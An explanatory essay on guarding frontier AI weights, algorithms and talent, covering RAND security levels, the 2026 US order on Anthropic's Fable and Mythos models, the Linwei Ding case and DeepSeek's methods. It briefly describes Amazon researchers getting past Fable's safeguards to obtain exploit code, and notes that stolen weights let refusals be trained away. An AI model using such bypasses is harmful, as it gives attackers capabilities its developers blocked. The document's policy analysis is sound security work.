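Someone who stole a model's weights would have to do little to remove its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos, which has fewer, to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Many of Fable's safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check conversations and block dangerous requests. These are separate from the model, so a thief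 could leave them out. Developers also train the model itself to refuse dangerous requests, but someone who has the weights can train the refusals away. The company also can't ban the thief's users or fix a weakness it later discovers in the stolen copy.

### Why a file is easier to defend than an idea

The weights of frontier models fill terabytes, so a company has a chance of noticing or blocking the transfer while someone is copying them. Many people work with the weights, but few need to read the whole file. RAND therefore recommends that staff use the weights only through software that resists copying. By contrast, many researchers need to know a model's architecture, and an engineer can memorize it.

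The size of model weights can make them harder to steal, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the weights fill 2 terabytes. Over a one-gigabit connection, a thief could copy them in about four and a half hours. If the company installed hardware that let only 100 kilobytes a second leave the servers, it could still send users roughly 25,000 tokens of text a second, but copying the weights would take 231 days even if the thief used the whole connection. Under the same limit, a page of notes about a training method would get out in a fraction of a second.

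The protection weakens as the company adds servers. A thief who controlled 100 such connections could take a different part of the file through each and finish in a little over two days. Some of RAND's experts thought these limits were extremely useful and easy to combine with normal service, while others thought they would fail to stop theft and would severely disrupt legitimate use.

### Thirty-eight ways to steal weights

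RAND's report is based on interviews with 32 experts and a review of published evidence, and it lists 38 methods of attack in nine categories. The researchers included a method if they found a real case of its use, if most of the experts who commented on it expected it to become practical, or if several experts reported secret cases. The experts then helped rate how feasible each method was for five grades of attacker.

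The 38 methods of stealing model weights range from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building. One uses a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker remote control of a computer. Eight are probably feasible only for the two strongest grades of attacker, so a company that prepares only for criminals may overlook them. Strong protection against one method also doesn't make up for weak protection against another, because a thief who finds a forgotten backup on a poorly secured server doesn't need to break into the main one.

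The five security levels that RAND later adapted for insights come from this report. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacks the defenses should stop | What the company adds to protect its weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur attempts | Keeps weights inside the company, encrypts them where practical and logs access |
| 2 | Opportunistic attacks by professionals | Stores weights only on servers, encrypts them in transit and tracks every copy |
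| 3 | Attacks by criminal syndicates, terrorist groups and disloyal employees | Uses dedicated devices and copy-resistant software, with two independent layers of security |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Isolates storage, limits output with hardware and keeps weights encrypted even while they run, with four layers |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Cuts stored weights off from all outside networks and supervises everyone who has access, with eight layers |

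Level 5 would also require the company to make its own hardware and software or buy them only from extremely reliable suppliers, and to verify the design of key components mathematically. Security would have to match what the US government requires for its most sensitive intelligence. If an important system failed, engineers might have to leave it broken rather than connect an outside device to repair it.

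A 2024 RAND report concluded that no company could reach level 5 yet, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. The main difficulty is that customers use the models over the internet. Sella Nevo, the report's lead author, said in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) that nobody has a reliable way to stop attackers from extracting the weights of an AI system connected to the internet. RAND recommends developing hardware that would hold the weights and allow only a narrow set of operations.

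Level 5 would affect fewer people than it may seem. Nevo said that most lab work doesn't require direct access to a frontier model's full weights, so only small groups would have to work under the strictest rules. In this respect, weights are easier to protect than algorithmic insights, which come up in researchers' everyday conversations.

The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but not about what would stop a state. Some thought level 3 was enough against any attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about whether a company must limit access to a few dozen people. The evidence is therefore much better for levels 1 to 3 than for levels 4 and 5.

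### What the labs say about their own security

By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). These policies cover information security. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, for example, has recommended security levels from about 2 to about 4, depending on what a model can do. However, a company may not have reached the level its policy recommends.

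Anthropic is also cautious about promising a security level. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" across the industry for two kinds of models: those that can replace the rare experts needed to design new biological or chemical weapons, and those that can automate AI research. But Anthropic does not commit to level 4 on its own, and its plans for these models don't mention a RAND level. It promises to maintain or improve its existing protections, which it calls ASL-3, and to fund ambitious security research.

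This is weaker than Anthropic's earlier policy. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, the company used to promise to pause development if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time. It now argues that some commitments make sense only if its competitors match them, because otherwise it might fall behind.

Readers have to rely on outsiders for an estimate of current security. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter, puts frontier companies at about level 3, which should stop criminals and insiders but not states. That estimate may be too high, given how quickly the Hacktron team reached OpenAI's codebase in July, although the team did not reach any weights.

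The newsletter also reports that in April 2026 an unauthorized group used access Anthropic had given a contractor to get into Mythos Preview, an earlier Mythos model, on the day of its limited release. Using a model on Anthropic's servers is less serious than having its weights, because the company can cut intruders off. But the incident shows that a contractor can be a weak point even for a model the company considers too dangerous for general release.

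### Export controls on the file

Governments can also restrict what a company does with its own weights. In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion rule put closed weights on the US export control list for the first time. According to Timewell, a Japanese firm, the rule covered models trained with more than about 10^26 operations and gave them their own control number, 4E091. It exempted open weights, since a license requirement can't prevent access to a file that has already been published.

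The rule also capped chip exports to particular countries. The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025, saying it "stifled American innovation", according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*.

The compute threshold would have become outdated. By Kaplan's account of Anthropic's training runs, it would have left out most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. The licensing rule also would not have stopped thieves, because an export control on weights mainly limits where a company may store its models and whom it may share them with.

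### The June 2026 order on Fable and Mythos

The US government went further in June 2026, when it restricted the use of two models, not only the transfer of their weights. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9 and received a letter from the Commerce Department three days later. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes an order to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

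The letter was an "is informed" notice, which tells a single company that it now needs a license for certain exports. Just Security notes that the department had often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, this was the first known US export control on a specific frontier model.

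The department cited a regulation on exports for military intelligence use in certain countries, including China and Russia (15 C.F.R. § 744.22), and a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security (50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1)). Harvard Law Review finds the regulation an odd basis for an order that covered foreigners of every nationality, and adds that the letter didn't explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible.

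The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, the White House's former lead official on AI, as saying the technique enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon." Anthropic replied that several weaker models could find the same flaws and every model it tested could write the same code.

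The department began relaxing the order on June 26, when it let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). The department withdrew the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access to Fable the next day. Anthropic said it had worked with the government on a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often. The company also promised the government earlier access to new models, faster warnings about ways around its safeguards, and computing power for joint research.

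Controls on weights and controls on access affect different people. Rozenshtein considers weights the best fit for export law because they are the technology itself. A control on weights would not affect ordinary users, who send requests to Anthropic's servers and receive only answers. It would affect foreign employees who work with the weights, possibly including researchers the company needs to fix the model, and could make it harder for American labs to hire from abroad.

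A control on access affects everyone who uses the model, but its legal basis is weaker. Under the regulations, a company exports technology to a foreigner inside the United States only if it releases the technology to them, and a Fable user never sees the weights, architecture or source code. The government could argue that users can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation. According to Harvard Law Review, this argument is unlikely to succeed, because giving a foreigner a finished program in the United States doesn't count as an export, even though a skilled engineer can work out some of its source code. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that members thought existing law didn't clearly cover it.

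The order kept customers from using the models for 18 days but did not make the weights harder to steal, so it provides little evidence about guarding them.

### How long a stolen model stays useful

One objection to putting weights first is that a stolen model soon goes out of date. Let the rival's lag be the time between the leader finishing a model and the rival building an equal one by itself. A theft then gives the rival an advantage for

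useful life = lag − age of the model when stolen − time to get it running

The table uses Wang's estimate that American labs are six to nine months ahead, and an assumed month for the thief to get the model running. The last row shows a case where chip controls and secrecy have stretched that lead to two years.

| Rival's lag | Age of the model when stolen | Useful life |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | New | 5 months |
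| 6 months | 3 months | 2 months |
| 9 months | New | 8 months |
| 9 months | 3 months | 5 months |
| 24 months | 3 months | 20 months |

In the cases with today's lag, a single theft saves China two to eight months, which is a modest gain if the contest lasts a decade. But the last row shows that the objection gets weaker as other protections improve, because a rival that couldn't get a country's chips and methods would gain much more from stealing its weights.

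The calculation also assumes that the thief steals only once. RAND notes that most intrusions by the most advanced hacking groups go undiscovered for years. A spy who could copy each new model as soon as it was finished would keep a rival only about a month behind in the models it could run, however far behind it was in building them. The ageing argument is therefore a reason to worry more about lasting intrusions than about single leaks.

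### Running the model and building the next one

A rival also needs chips to run a stolen model. If one copy of a frontier model takes 40 H100s, in line with the earlier estimate of a few dozen chips, a data center with Horinger's estimated capacity could run about 2,000 copies. Each copy could handle many requests at once. That would be plenty for a hacking campaign or a research program, but not for a service with hundreds of millions of users. The United States could still run far more copies.

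The need for chips does little to stop anyone who wants to run only a single copy. Forty of Nvidia's newer B300 chips would cost about $1.6 million at Epoch's rough price. A criminal group could afford that or rent the chips instead.

The thief gets one model and not the ability to make the next, which is why the weights file fell behind chips and talent in the worked example. That example was slightly too harsh, because it assumed that a stolen model gives no help with training. In practice, a rival could keep training the stolen model and so save itself a pretraining run. It could also use the model's answers as training data, without the limits that companies place on paying customers. Both would help with the next generation, but the rival would still need its own researchers and experiments to stay level after that. (A stolen model that could do AI research by itself would be another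 matter.)

### When a similar model is free

Guarding a closed model is worth little if anyone can download one that is nearly as good. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* notes that two Chinese companies released strong open models around the time of the June order, first Moonshot with Kimi K2.7-Code and then Z.ai with GLM-5.2. Anthropic's tests showed that Kimi K2.7 could reproduce the findings in the Amazon report.

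That result shows the reported findings were not unique to Fable, but it doesn't show that open models equal Mythos. Anthropic also wanted the order lifted, so it had an interest in showing that the findings were ordinary. The UK's AI Security Institute compared two closed models on a multi-step simulated cyberattack. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three, too few attempts to tell the models apart.

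RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* argues that the debate pays too much attention to closed models, because open ones have nearly caught up on some cybersecurity tests and the operator's skill and tools also matter. But it accepts that closed models are still better at the hardest part, working out how to exploit a flaw. Stealing a closed model would give that advantage to attackers who can't train one themselves.

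If a Chinese company can build and publish a model almost as good as the best American model, it has little to gain by stealing that model's weights. It might gain more from the methods behind the next one.

### When one theft is enough

The best reply to these objections is that some models could do great harm in a short time. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. The company gave it to defenders first so they could repair their systems. A thief who had the model during that time could attack systems the defenders hadn't yet repaired, and it would hardly matter that a better model came out half a year later.

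The loss from a stolen model should be measured by the damage the theft causes, not by the lead time it costs the developer. Suppose a stolen model would cause $2 billion of damage a month for five months, and better security would lower the chance of theft by 10 percentage points. That security would prevent $1 billion of expected damage, even if the theft brought the rival no closer to building its own frontier model. These numbers are invented, and nobody has a reliable estimate of the real damage.

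Anthropic seems to take the danger seriously. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's analysis of the company's report of the same name, finds that concern about cyberattacks drove changes throughout the company's report, including in its appendix on weight security. Offensive hacking is not one of the four threats the company's policy formally covers.

Guarding American weights doesn't protect against dangerous models that other countries build themselves. In a 2026 statement on open weights, Anthropic argues that the most dangerous model may be one that a rival trains in secret and gives only to China's military and security services. If so, the danger a single model can pose is a reason to restrict chips as well as to guard weights.

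The case for spending more on protecting weights depends on which thieves a company wants to stop. If the newsletter's estimate of level 3 is right, companies can already stop most criminal and terrorist groups, and further spending would go mainly to stopping states. China has its own frontier developers, so a theft would usually gain it only months. North Korea would gain much more because it has no frontier lab that could use stolen training methods or a large shipment of chips, and for a state like that, the finished model is by far the most useful of the four assets. RAND cites allegations that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations.

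## The case for guarding talent

A thief who copies a finished model still lacks the people who could build its successor. In the worked example, equal talent gave the rival little advantage at first but a large one by the fourth year. People who would put talent first agree on this but recommend two conflicting policies. The restrictive policy keeps researchers and their know-how away from the rival through vetting, travel limits, employment contracts and prosecutions. The open policy attracts as many of the world's best researchers as possible and tries to keep them. The policies conflict because many of the people an American lab would most like to hire come from China.

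Both policies assume that skilled researchers are scarce and that a thief can't get everything they know from a file.

### What a published recipe leaves out

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 described the model's design, size and training data. Meta had enough chips to follow it, and in 2022 released OPT-175B, a model of the same size. Meta's paper on OPT reports that hardware failures forced engineers to restart the training run by hand at least 35 times in two months. When the model's loss shot up, they went back to an earlier saved copy and continued with a different setting. The published description helped them build a working model, but they had to learn for themselves how to keep such a large run going.

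DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in late 2024 that it had trained its much larger V3 model without ever going back to an earlier saved copy. Better chips and methods may explain much of the difference, but DeepSeek's engineers had also trained several large models by then.

Some ideas spread easily through papers. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a House committee that Z.ai and other Chinese labs had adopted a DeepSeek design that makes models cheaper to run. A rival can quickly test a compact change like that. Papers are less helpful for choosing data, avoiding settings that failed, and making the many small repairs that keep thousands of chips working together.

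The need for tacit knowledge therefore delays a capable rival more than it stops one. By the earlier calculation, stealing a method that triples efficiency saves a rival almost six months. If the thief needed four months to get the method working, the theft would save less than two months. Hiring someone who had already used the method could remove most of that delay, and that person could also help with the next method.

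The delay is probably short for Chinese labs, which already employ people who have trained large models, and would be much longer for a country with no such people. The delay may shrink everywhere if, as Lohn expects, organizations write down more of their know-how for AI agents to use.

### Are researchers scarcer than chips?

The best-known evidence that people are the scarcer input is a 2023 CSET survey, *The Main Resource is the Human*. Two of the survey's designers said in a 2024 AIhub interview, *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research*, that they wanted to ask researchers what holds AI research back because policymakers had dominated that debate.

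In a survey, more than 400 researchers were asked what had made their projects succeed, what they would buy with more money and why they had rejected ideas. More of them named talent than compute as important to a project's success, as a priority for extra funding and as a limit on which projects they chose. They also rejected projects for lack of data more often than for lack of compute. In a later paper on the survey, Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues count more than 500 participants, all in the United States, and reach the same conclusion.

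The survey also found that most academics did not name compute as a major reason they might leave for industry, which casts doubt on the idea that a country with more chips will automatically attract researchers.

However, the researchers answered the survey in June and July 2022, according to CSET's survey materials, *Compute Survey 2022*. That was before ChatGPT and the huge spending on data centers that followed. The respondents who used the most compute, who are also the most like frontier lab staff, worried more than others about getting enough of it.

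The survey's lead author, Musser (2023), didn't present it as a study of frontier labs and argued that policy should respond to the whole AI field and "not just to a few important but anomalous language models." The dispute about protection mostly concerns those few models, so the survey applies to it only indirectly.

The answers also describe what American researchers lacked, which may not be what Chinese researchers lack. Chan says that Chinese labs, especially startups, are short of compute and have turned to algorithms and engineering to make up for it. If Americans are mainly short of colleagues and the Chinese are mainly short of chips, the United States would speed up its own research more by hiring and slow China's more by withholding chips. The survey therefore supports attracting researchers more than it supports denying them to a rival.

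### Where DeepSeek's authors trained

DeepSeek's success raised the question of whether China still needs researchers with American training. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) traces where the researchers named on the company's first five papers had studied or worked, using their publication records in OpenAlex, a public catalog of research. The Hoover Institution published an update in June 2026 that added two more papers.

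| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek papers covered | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Entire recorded career at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Any US affiliation, past or present | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| Median citations per author | 249 | 681 |

In the first study, 31 of the 49 authors with US affiliations had spent only one year in the United States. Nine had stayed five years or longer, and only three of them still had a US affiliation. The authors with US experience were also cited more often than the rest. Zegart and Johnston conclude that American institutions train researchers who then strengthen China's AI industry, and that export controls alone can't solve this problem.

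The first half of that conclusion needs caution, because a sample of people who wrote papers for a Chinese company will include many who went back to China and leave out the Chinese researchers who stayed in America and joined American labs. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, avoided this problem by following 100 leading Chinese researchers who were working at American institutions in 2019. By late 2025, 87 were still at American institutions.

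OpenAlex also seems to have mixed up people who share a name. The list of US institutions in the 2025 study includes a children's hospital, a cancer center and several drug companies, which are unlikely employers for people building language models. The study also lists DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as moving repeatedly between the US and China, although published biographies describe a career in China. Such errors probably inflate the citation counts, which Zegart and Johnston use to argue that DeepSeek's staff were more experienced than the press had reported.

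The author lists are broad. Of the 197 people credited on the V3 paper, about 30 labeled data and 17 worked in business or compliance. The people most worth protecting or recruiting are a much smaller group. The study identifies 31 who contributed to all five papers, and the update finds 31 who contributed to all seven, so the core team evidently stayed together or at least kept receiving credit.

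The finding that most authors had never left China is more reliable, because confusing them with namesakes abroad would usually add foreign affiliations to their records. The true share with purely Chinese careers may therefore be higher than 54 percent. This is a serious problem for the restrictive policy, because DeepSeek could still have recruited more than half of these people if the United States had never admitted any Chinese students.

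### Where leading researchers study and work

The broadest figures come from MacroPolo, a former think tank on the Chinese economy. *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2* (2024) uses papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, to identify top researchers, and counts them as coming from the country where they earned their first degree. Between the 2019 and 2022 conferences, the share of these researchers from China rose from 29 to 47 percent. The share working in China rose from 11 to 28 percent, while the share working in the United States fell from 59 to 42 percent.

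China therefore trained far more of these researchers than it employed, and the United States was still the largest employer. A policy that made Chinese researchers unwelcome would risk much of that advantage. But the trend favored China even before its labs came close to the frontier.

The figures are four years old, and conference papers are becoming a worse guide to who works at the frontier. American companies now publish less of their research, so some of their best people no longer appear in these counts. Chinese labs publish more openly, which could make China's share of leading researchers look larger than it is.

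### The Linwei Ding case

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The files described Google's AI chips, the software that lets them communicate, and the system that combines thousands of them into a supercomputer. A company that fails to guard against insiders can therefore lose secrets about its other assets, such as compute.

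While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese company and then founded another, Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He applied to a government talent program in Shanghai, writing that he planned to help China reach an international level of computing power. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, and police arrested him the following March.

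At the trial in January 2026, the defense said that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the files, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). The jury took three hours to convict him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which is theft intended to benefit a foreign government. The Justice Department called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage.

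In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage convictions but let the theft convictions stand. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reports that the judge found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government or that Ding meant to give secrets to anyone in it. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the ruling, which describes the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble."

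Each carried up to ten years in prison. On September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to one year minus a day in prison, two years of supervised release and almost $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing.

On October 19 the State Department used a 2023 law against the theft of American trade secrets to sanction Zhisuan, the investment firm MiraclePlus and three entities connected to MiraclePlus. These sanctions don't depend on a jury. VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that they stop Americans from buying significant amounts of the entities' shares or bonds. The sanctions may make investors more careful about whom they back, but they won't recover any information.

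Ding's case is weak evidence that prosecution protects secrets. He copied files for months before anyone stopped him, and he was arrested almost two years after the first upload. The sentence may not deter an engineer who expects to make a fortune. Other courts have been stricter. One engineer received 46 months for stealing missile-detection technology, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*. But prison is no threat to someone who has already left for a country that won't extradite them.

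The Ding case doesn't settle how useful stolen documents are without the right people. Nobody showed that Ding had built the supercomputer he described to investors, but he was arrested within three months of leaving Google and had little chance to try.

### Visas, knowledge controls and non-competes

Governments can act before a theft occurs. Since 2020 the United States has refused visas to Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's military. This can keep a particular person out of a sensitive laboratory. But the applicant can continue the same research in China, and the Hoover figures suggest that Chinese universities are good enough to make this a realistic alternative.

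Export law also covers knowledge. Under the "deemed export" rule, a company may need a license to share controlled technology with a foreign employee in the United States, as if it were shipping the technology to that person's country. The rule doesn't apply to published research or to technology the government hasn't listed, so it may not cover a company's unlisted training techniques. A broader rule would be disruptive, since it could cover a lab's own foreign staff, as the June 2026 order on Fable and Mythos did.

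Non-compete agreements bar employees from joining a competitor for some time after they leave. They suit secrets that soon go out of date, since a researcher who has waited a year brings the competitor older knowledge. But California, where most of the leading American labs are based, enforces almost none of them. Chinese law allows agreements of up to two years for senior and technical staff and others with access to secrets, as long as the employer pays compensation.

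A company and its country may want different things. When a researcher leaves OpenAI for Anthropic, OpenAI loses something but the United States doesn't, and the country may gain if good ideas spread faster among its labs. Non-competes hinder that movement. They are also least useful against the move that worries Washington most, because an American court can't easily stop someone from working in Beijing.

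No study has measured how much lead time any of these rules preserves in AI. Their limits are clearer than their benefits, partly because there is no record of any leaks they prevent.

### China's restrictions on its own researchers

China recruits talent from abroad and restricts travel by some of its own AI researchers. Government talent programs, such as the one Ding applied to, encourage people to bring their skills to China. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid traveling to the United States. The Information reported soon afterward that some DeepSeek employees could not travel freely and that the company's owner was holding their passports.

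These reports suggest that Beijing also regards its researchers' knowledge as worth guarding. A travel limit makes it harder for foreign companies to recruit them or foreign intelligence services to question them. But it also keeps them from conferences where they could learn from others, and it gives ambitious people a reason to leave before they become important enough to restrict. DeepSeek has continued to publish its methods, so the limits mostly protect knowledge that its papers leave out.

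The United States has fewer ways to keep people. It can make staying attractive, but it can't take away an engineer's passport just because a competitor might hire them.

### The people whom restrictions drive away

The main objection to the restrictive policy is that it drives away researchers the leader needs. The best test of this is the Justice Department's crackdown on academics with ties to China, which began in 2018. Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, was the first to stand trial. According to Times Higher Education's *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu* (2021), the jury could not agree, and the judge later acquitted him, finding that he had been caught in confusing rules and had made no definitive attempt to deceive the government.

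The crackdown worried many people whom prosecutors never charged. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities for *Caught in the crossfire* (2023), and about six in ten had thought about leaving the country. Many of them may never leave, and AI researchers at private companies may feel differently. Still, the United States employs so many Chinese researchers that it would lose a lot if even a small fraction of them left.

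Defenders of restrictions reply that insiders are a main route for leaks, and the experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted would agree. In October 2026, a court kept a former OpenAI engineer in custody for allegedly hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Prosecutors cited ties to Saudi Arabia, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*. If the accusation is true, rules aimed at Chinese nationals would have missed this insider.

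An example with invented numbers shows what each side of the argument has to prove. Suppose the leader has 100 top researchers and the rival has 50. Each has a fixed supply of chips, and its research speed is proportional to its number of researchers raised to the power 0.55, the exponent on labor in Greenblatt's model.

| What happens | Leader's researchers | Rival's researchers | Leader's speed | Rival's speed |
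|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody moves | 100 | 50 | 100% | 100% |
| Ten move from the rival to the leader | 110 | 40 | 105% | 88% |
| Ten move from the leader to the rival | 90 | 60 | 94% | 111% |

Each move counts twice, because one side gains the person the other side loses. The effect is larger for the side with fewer researchers.

The earlier example of leakage can now include these speeds. The leader's methods improved threefold a year and the rival's 1.5-fold, and a share L of the difference leaked. If v and r are the two sides' speeds as shares of their original speeds, the gap in methods grows each year by a factor of

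growth in the gap = (3^v / 1.5^r)^(1 − L)

If no researchers move and half of the difference leaks, the gap grows 1.41-fold a year. If a security rule drives ten researchers to the rival, it has to cut leakage from 50 percent to about 41 percent to keep the gap growing at that rate. This assumes that the ten take no secrets with them. If they do, the rule could increase leakage in its first year.

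A rule that stops one well-placed spy might easily achieve such a cut. Excluding people by nationality would drive away many researchers who would never have leaked anything, and it would miss insiders who come from other countries or work only for themselves. Limiting each secret to the staff who need it, whatever their nationality, is less likely to drive people away, though it slows their work. The strictest vetting and travel rules, at RAND's levels 4 and 5, would be harder to impose without losing staff.

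The open policy's weakness is that it works slowly. Musser acknowledges that such policies can be politically charged or slow to produce results, unlike buying chips or denying them to others. A student who arrives this year may not lead a research team for a decade. Hiring experienced researchers is much faster, but they are scarce and other employers want them too.

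## What DeepSeek shows about each position

People on all sides cite DeepSeek because its models came close to the leading American ones using chips that the US government had tried to limit. The company belongs to Liang Wenfeng, who built the hedge fund High-Flyer and then used its money and computers for AI research. DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model based on V3, in January 2025. Nvidia's share price then fell about 17 percent.

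### What the $5.6 million paid for

Much of the alarm came from V3's low price. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 H800s, chips Nvidia designed for China after the first export controls. The last row of the table comes from the revised *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) paper.

| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
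| Extending the length of text V3 can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training V3 | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total for V3 | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |
| Turning V3 into R1 | 147,000 | $0.294 million |

The $2 is an assumed rental price, and the total covers only the final training of V3. DeepSeek stated in the same report that it excluded earlier research and experiments. The R1 figure also excludes trials the company ran with a smaller model on older A100 chips.

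Estimates for the whole company are far higher. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* put DeepSeek's spending on servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million. The $1.6 billion isn't fairly comparable to the $5.6 million, because the servers can train many models and DeepSeek shares them with High-Flyer, which uses them for trading.

DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, a mix of H100s, H800s and H20s. If so, the final training of V3 took as many chip-hours as the whole fleet supplies in just over two days. V3's low training cost is therefore compatible with DeepSeek's high spending, as the two are in Kaplan's account of Claude.

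The American figure in the comparison was often wrong too. Dario Amodei disclosed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models V3 came close to, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, not billions. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which took 30.84 million hours to train on H100s, about 11 times as many hours as V3. That ratio partly reflects Meta's methods, which many people consider inefficient.

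### How V3 and R1 save compute

V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. In this design, called a mixture of experts, most layers contain many small networks (the experts) and a router that sends each token to the eight it scores as most suitable. At six operations per active weight per token, pretraining took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the 10^26 in Kaplan's statement. Using every weight for every token would have taken 18 times as many.

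The router tends to overuse some experts and neglect others, which leaves some chips idle. Developers usually correct this by adding a penalty to the training loss, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an offset b and had the router choose the experts with the highest values of

score + b

After each training step, the system lowers the offset b for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones. The offset affects only which experts the router chooses, not how much weight their results get.

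V3's second technique saves memory. When a model writes text, it consults two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every earlier token. These fill the chip's memory as a conversation gets longer. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention stores one short list, c, and rebuilds the key and value from it:

c = W₁ × h

key = W₂ × c

value = W₃ × c

Here h is the model's internal representation of the token, and W₁, W₂ and W₃ are learned matrices. The model also stores a few numbers that record the token's position. According to a July 2024 interview with Liang, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, the method cuts this memory to 5–13 percent of what the usual design needs.

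DeepSeek also did most of V3's multiplications with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles their speed. Eight bits cover a narrow range, so one extreme value can make all the numbers that share its scale less precise. DeepSeek therefore scaled the numbers in small groups. It found that the H800 kept only about 14 bits when adding up 8-bit products, which caused errors of almost 2 percent in one test. Its engineers fixed this by regularly moving the partial sums to a more precise part of the chip. In trials on two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25 percent of the loss from 16-bit training.

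The H800 computes as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. Because V3's experts are spread over many machines, its chips would have spent about as long communicating as computing if they had done one after the other. DeepSeek's DualPipe schedule lets the chips do both at once. DeepSeek also sent each token to at most four machines, because data moved about three times as fast within a machine as between machines.

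R1's gains came from reinforcement learning. The model writes 16 answers to a question, and a program checks each one, for example by comparing it with the known solution to a math problem. Each answer then gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that question.

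DeepSeek first used this method alone, without human examples of reasoning, to train a model called R1-Zero. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek used several thousand readable examples and further rounds of training to produce R1.

| Technique | What was already public | What DeepSeek added | Connection to chip limits |
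|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Google's GShard (2020) and Mistral's Mixtral (January 2024) | Smaller experts, published in January 2024, and the balancing offsets | Saves computation on any chip |
| Compressed attention memory | Multi-query attention (2019), another way to save memory | Its own compression method, published with V2 in May 2024 | Saves memory, mainly when serving users |
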